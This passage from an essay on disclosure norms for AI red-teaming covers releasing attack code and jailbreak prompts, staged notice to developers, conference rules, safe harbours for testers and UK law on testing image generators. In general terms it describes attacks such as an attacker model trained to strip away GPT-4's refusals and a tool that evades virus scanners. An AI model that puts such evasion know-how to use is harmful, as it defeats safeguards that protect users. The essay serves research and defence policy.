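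Where code or altered apps were available, some of the earlier results could not be reproduced. One well-known attack, run as published, produced only four installable apps from 100 attempts against one detector, and none of the four ran properly. Only eight of 50 apps released with another attack still behaved as they had before they were altered. A defender who relied on the original papers would have overestimated both attacks, and nobody could have found the errors from a description alone.

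DroidBreaker also poses a real risk because it works on commercial products. Tested against about 70 virus scanners, it cut the average share that flagged an app from 27% to 13%, with at most ten queries per app. A licence may deter companies and give the tool's creators grounds to demand that a website remove a misused copy, but it will not stop someone who already writes malware. Criminals used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike for years despite its restricted sale. Scano and colleagues' ethics statement also mentions disclaimers and usage guidelines, but not advance notice to the scanners' makers.

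*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley) releases its evaluation code, its scores and a language model trained to write attacks. It withholds the successful prompts, but researchers can request them. It also withholds two of the five test goals, offering summaries to "verified AI safety researchers".

This protects the prompts better than it limits people's ability to make new ones. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker model to remove that obstacle. Anyone who downloads the model can avoid those refusals too. The model needs powerful hardware, as the experiment used four data-centre graphics cards, but people can rent those.

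Withholding the prompts also makes the results harder to check. The experiment had only 15 conversations, one for each combination of goal and target model, and four of them succeeded. If another team ran the released attacker and got two or seven successes, it could not easily tell whether the difference came from the prompts, the targets or chance.

Access on request works best for people the gatekeeper knows or can easily check. A researcher at a famous laboratory can write from an official address, but a student elsewhere may have no way to prove good intentions. This system could also easily deny other people's data to someone like Owiredu-Ashley, who worked alone without institutional funding and could not afford a planned study of 6,000 conversations. Published criteria, a deadline for replies and a route of appeal would make it fairer, though someone would have to pay to run it.

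The most cautious choice is to describe only how attacks work. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, which surveys 50 papers on attacks and defences that use diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. They left out harmful prompts, model outputs and attack code. They argue that the surveyed work is already public, and that a clear overview helps defenders and policymakers more than it helps attackers, who would read dozens of papers anyway. An overview saves those attackers some reading but doesn't give them a working tool.

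A survey can describe attacks in general terms, because a reader who doubts a result can check the original paper. But if a paper introducing a new attack gave only a general description, readers would have to take its success rate on trust, and defenders could not test their own systems against the attack.

There is a strong case for releasing the full code of a prompt optimiser tested on harmless targets, because the experiments reveal no way past a safeguard and other researchers need the code to check the results. If the targets are real safeguards, researchers can release the search program with harmless examples and share the working prompts only with the developers and a few reviewers. Withholding the prompts gives less protection if the program needs only a new objective to attack the safeguards again. In that case, researchers have to judge the code by what it can do, even if the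 examples released with it are harmless.

### Telling developers first

In software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately to the company and sets a date for publishing it. This gives the company time to write a patch but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

Failures of generative models fit this arrangement poorly because they may have no complete fix. A company can sometimes block a particular technique quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but the underlying weakness may remain for years. Researchers who waited for a complete fix might never publish, while those who published everything after 90 days might release prompts that still worked.

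One solution is to release the finding and the prompts at different times. The researcher can send the working prompts to the developer at once, publish the general finding after a short fixed period, and release the prompts only after new tests show that they no longer work. The fixed date still prevents a company from suppressing the finding. If the attack transfers between models, the researcher has to tell several developers, and the slowest one shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely.

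Researchers need to decide separately what to release about open-weight models, since no patch can reach every downloaded copy. Notifying the developer still lets it correct the next version and warn companies that run the current one. Maple and colleagues consider disclosure especially risky for these models, yet all eight models they tested are open-weight. The overall grades they published show which models are weaker, but not how to attack them.

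A useful report also has to account for randomness in the model's outputs. If an attack prompt succeeds 30% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has about a 17% chance of seeing no failure. Researchers should therefore state how many outputs they sampled, how many failed, which model version produced them and when. The developer can then repeat the test after a repair, preferably with a new search for attacks as well as the old prompts.

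Not every attack justifies this work, and the well-known techniques in *ADVERSA* arguably did not. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that researchers consider contacting providers before releasing an attack, particularly if it works on closed commercial systems. They found that some researchers release code openly while others delay it, and they call for a more uniform norm but don't say what it should be.

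### What conferences require

Security conferences have borrowed much of their approach to disclosure from software. In its 2024 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with their ethical obligations. That may give vendors enough time to block a list of prompts, but not to fix the weakness those prompts exploit.

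USENIX Security, another leading conference, tightened its rules for papers in 2025, requiring authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data by default or justify keeping them private. Authors can still withhold attack prompts if they explain why releasing them would be dangerous, so the rule mainly prevents authors from withholding material without explanation.

The 2025 checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked authors about possible harms and, if they were releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, about safeguards such as usage rules or restricted access. Authors could answer "no" if they justified it. The checklist did not set a standard notice period for attacks on models.

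Researchers may not follow written rules, and Happe and Cito's audit found no sign that those who bypassed a model's safeguards had told the provider. Reviewers could ask for the date the bypass was reported and the developer's reply, which would be easier to check than a general statement about benefits to society.

### Protection and access for testers

Someone who tests a commercial model without permission may break its terms of service. The company could then suspend their account or threaten legal action, even if they planned to report the results. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

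The second promise is harder to keep, because attackers would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies approve researchers, or giving suspended users a fair appeal. Approval in advance would create the same problem for less connected people as sharing prompts on request, whereas an appeal would help anyone with good evidence, but only after their work had been interrupted.

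Bug bounties, like the one for Anthropic's classifiers, give testers permission, payment and a clearly defined target. The company gets working attacks without public release. But the company chooses which failures count, so a bounty limited to dangerous chemistry will not pay someone who finds a different problem.

In late 2026, two companies agreed to give selected evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. The company can demand narrow redactions but cannot block METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

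OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed area of work. These organisations can publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements let evaluators examine dangerous details without putting them online, and the right to publish makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result. But the arrangements do little to help researchers outside the chosen organisations. Outsiders also can't repeat a test if the report leaves out the prompts and the system is private, so they have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

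### When the test itself is a crime

A company's permission cannot protect a tester from criminal law. This matters most when testing whether image generators will produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing such images is illegal in the UK even when they are entirely synthetic. Automated search is particularly unsuitable for this testing, since every success would create another illegal image.

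Testers could commit an offence by inadvertently producing a child sexual abuse image, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a charity that works to remove such images from the internet. Developers have therefore relied on what the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls "indirect and imperfect methods". The UK government argued in a policy paper that, without continuous testing, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

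In November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a plan to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities to run these tests. The resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its section on testing came into force on 29 June.

That section lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, create legal defences through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. A tester is protected only once the regulations are in force and the minister has authorised that tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make it a crime to break the conditions. They can also cover tests for other illegal material, such as extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults.

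AISI expects only a small number of organisations to receive authorisation. It is helping to design conditions that prevent images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Independent researchers will probably have to keep using indirect tests, such as checking whether a generator refuses lawful content that its developer also forbids. Those tests may miss failures that affect only illegal content.

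The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This could affect the release of tools, because the definition includes programs, electronic information and services. It might therefore cover a search program or a set of prompts adapted for that purpose, as well as a model. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models to produce such images and "will not criminalise AI developers".

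This offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. It includes a defence for people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the regulations on authorised testing can add another. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act* guide warns police forces that many parts of the Act still depend on later regulations and start dates.

Before a model is released, authorised testing could show its developer which safeguards fail. AISI acknowledges that such checks cannot fully prevent misuse after release, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.
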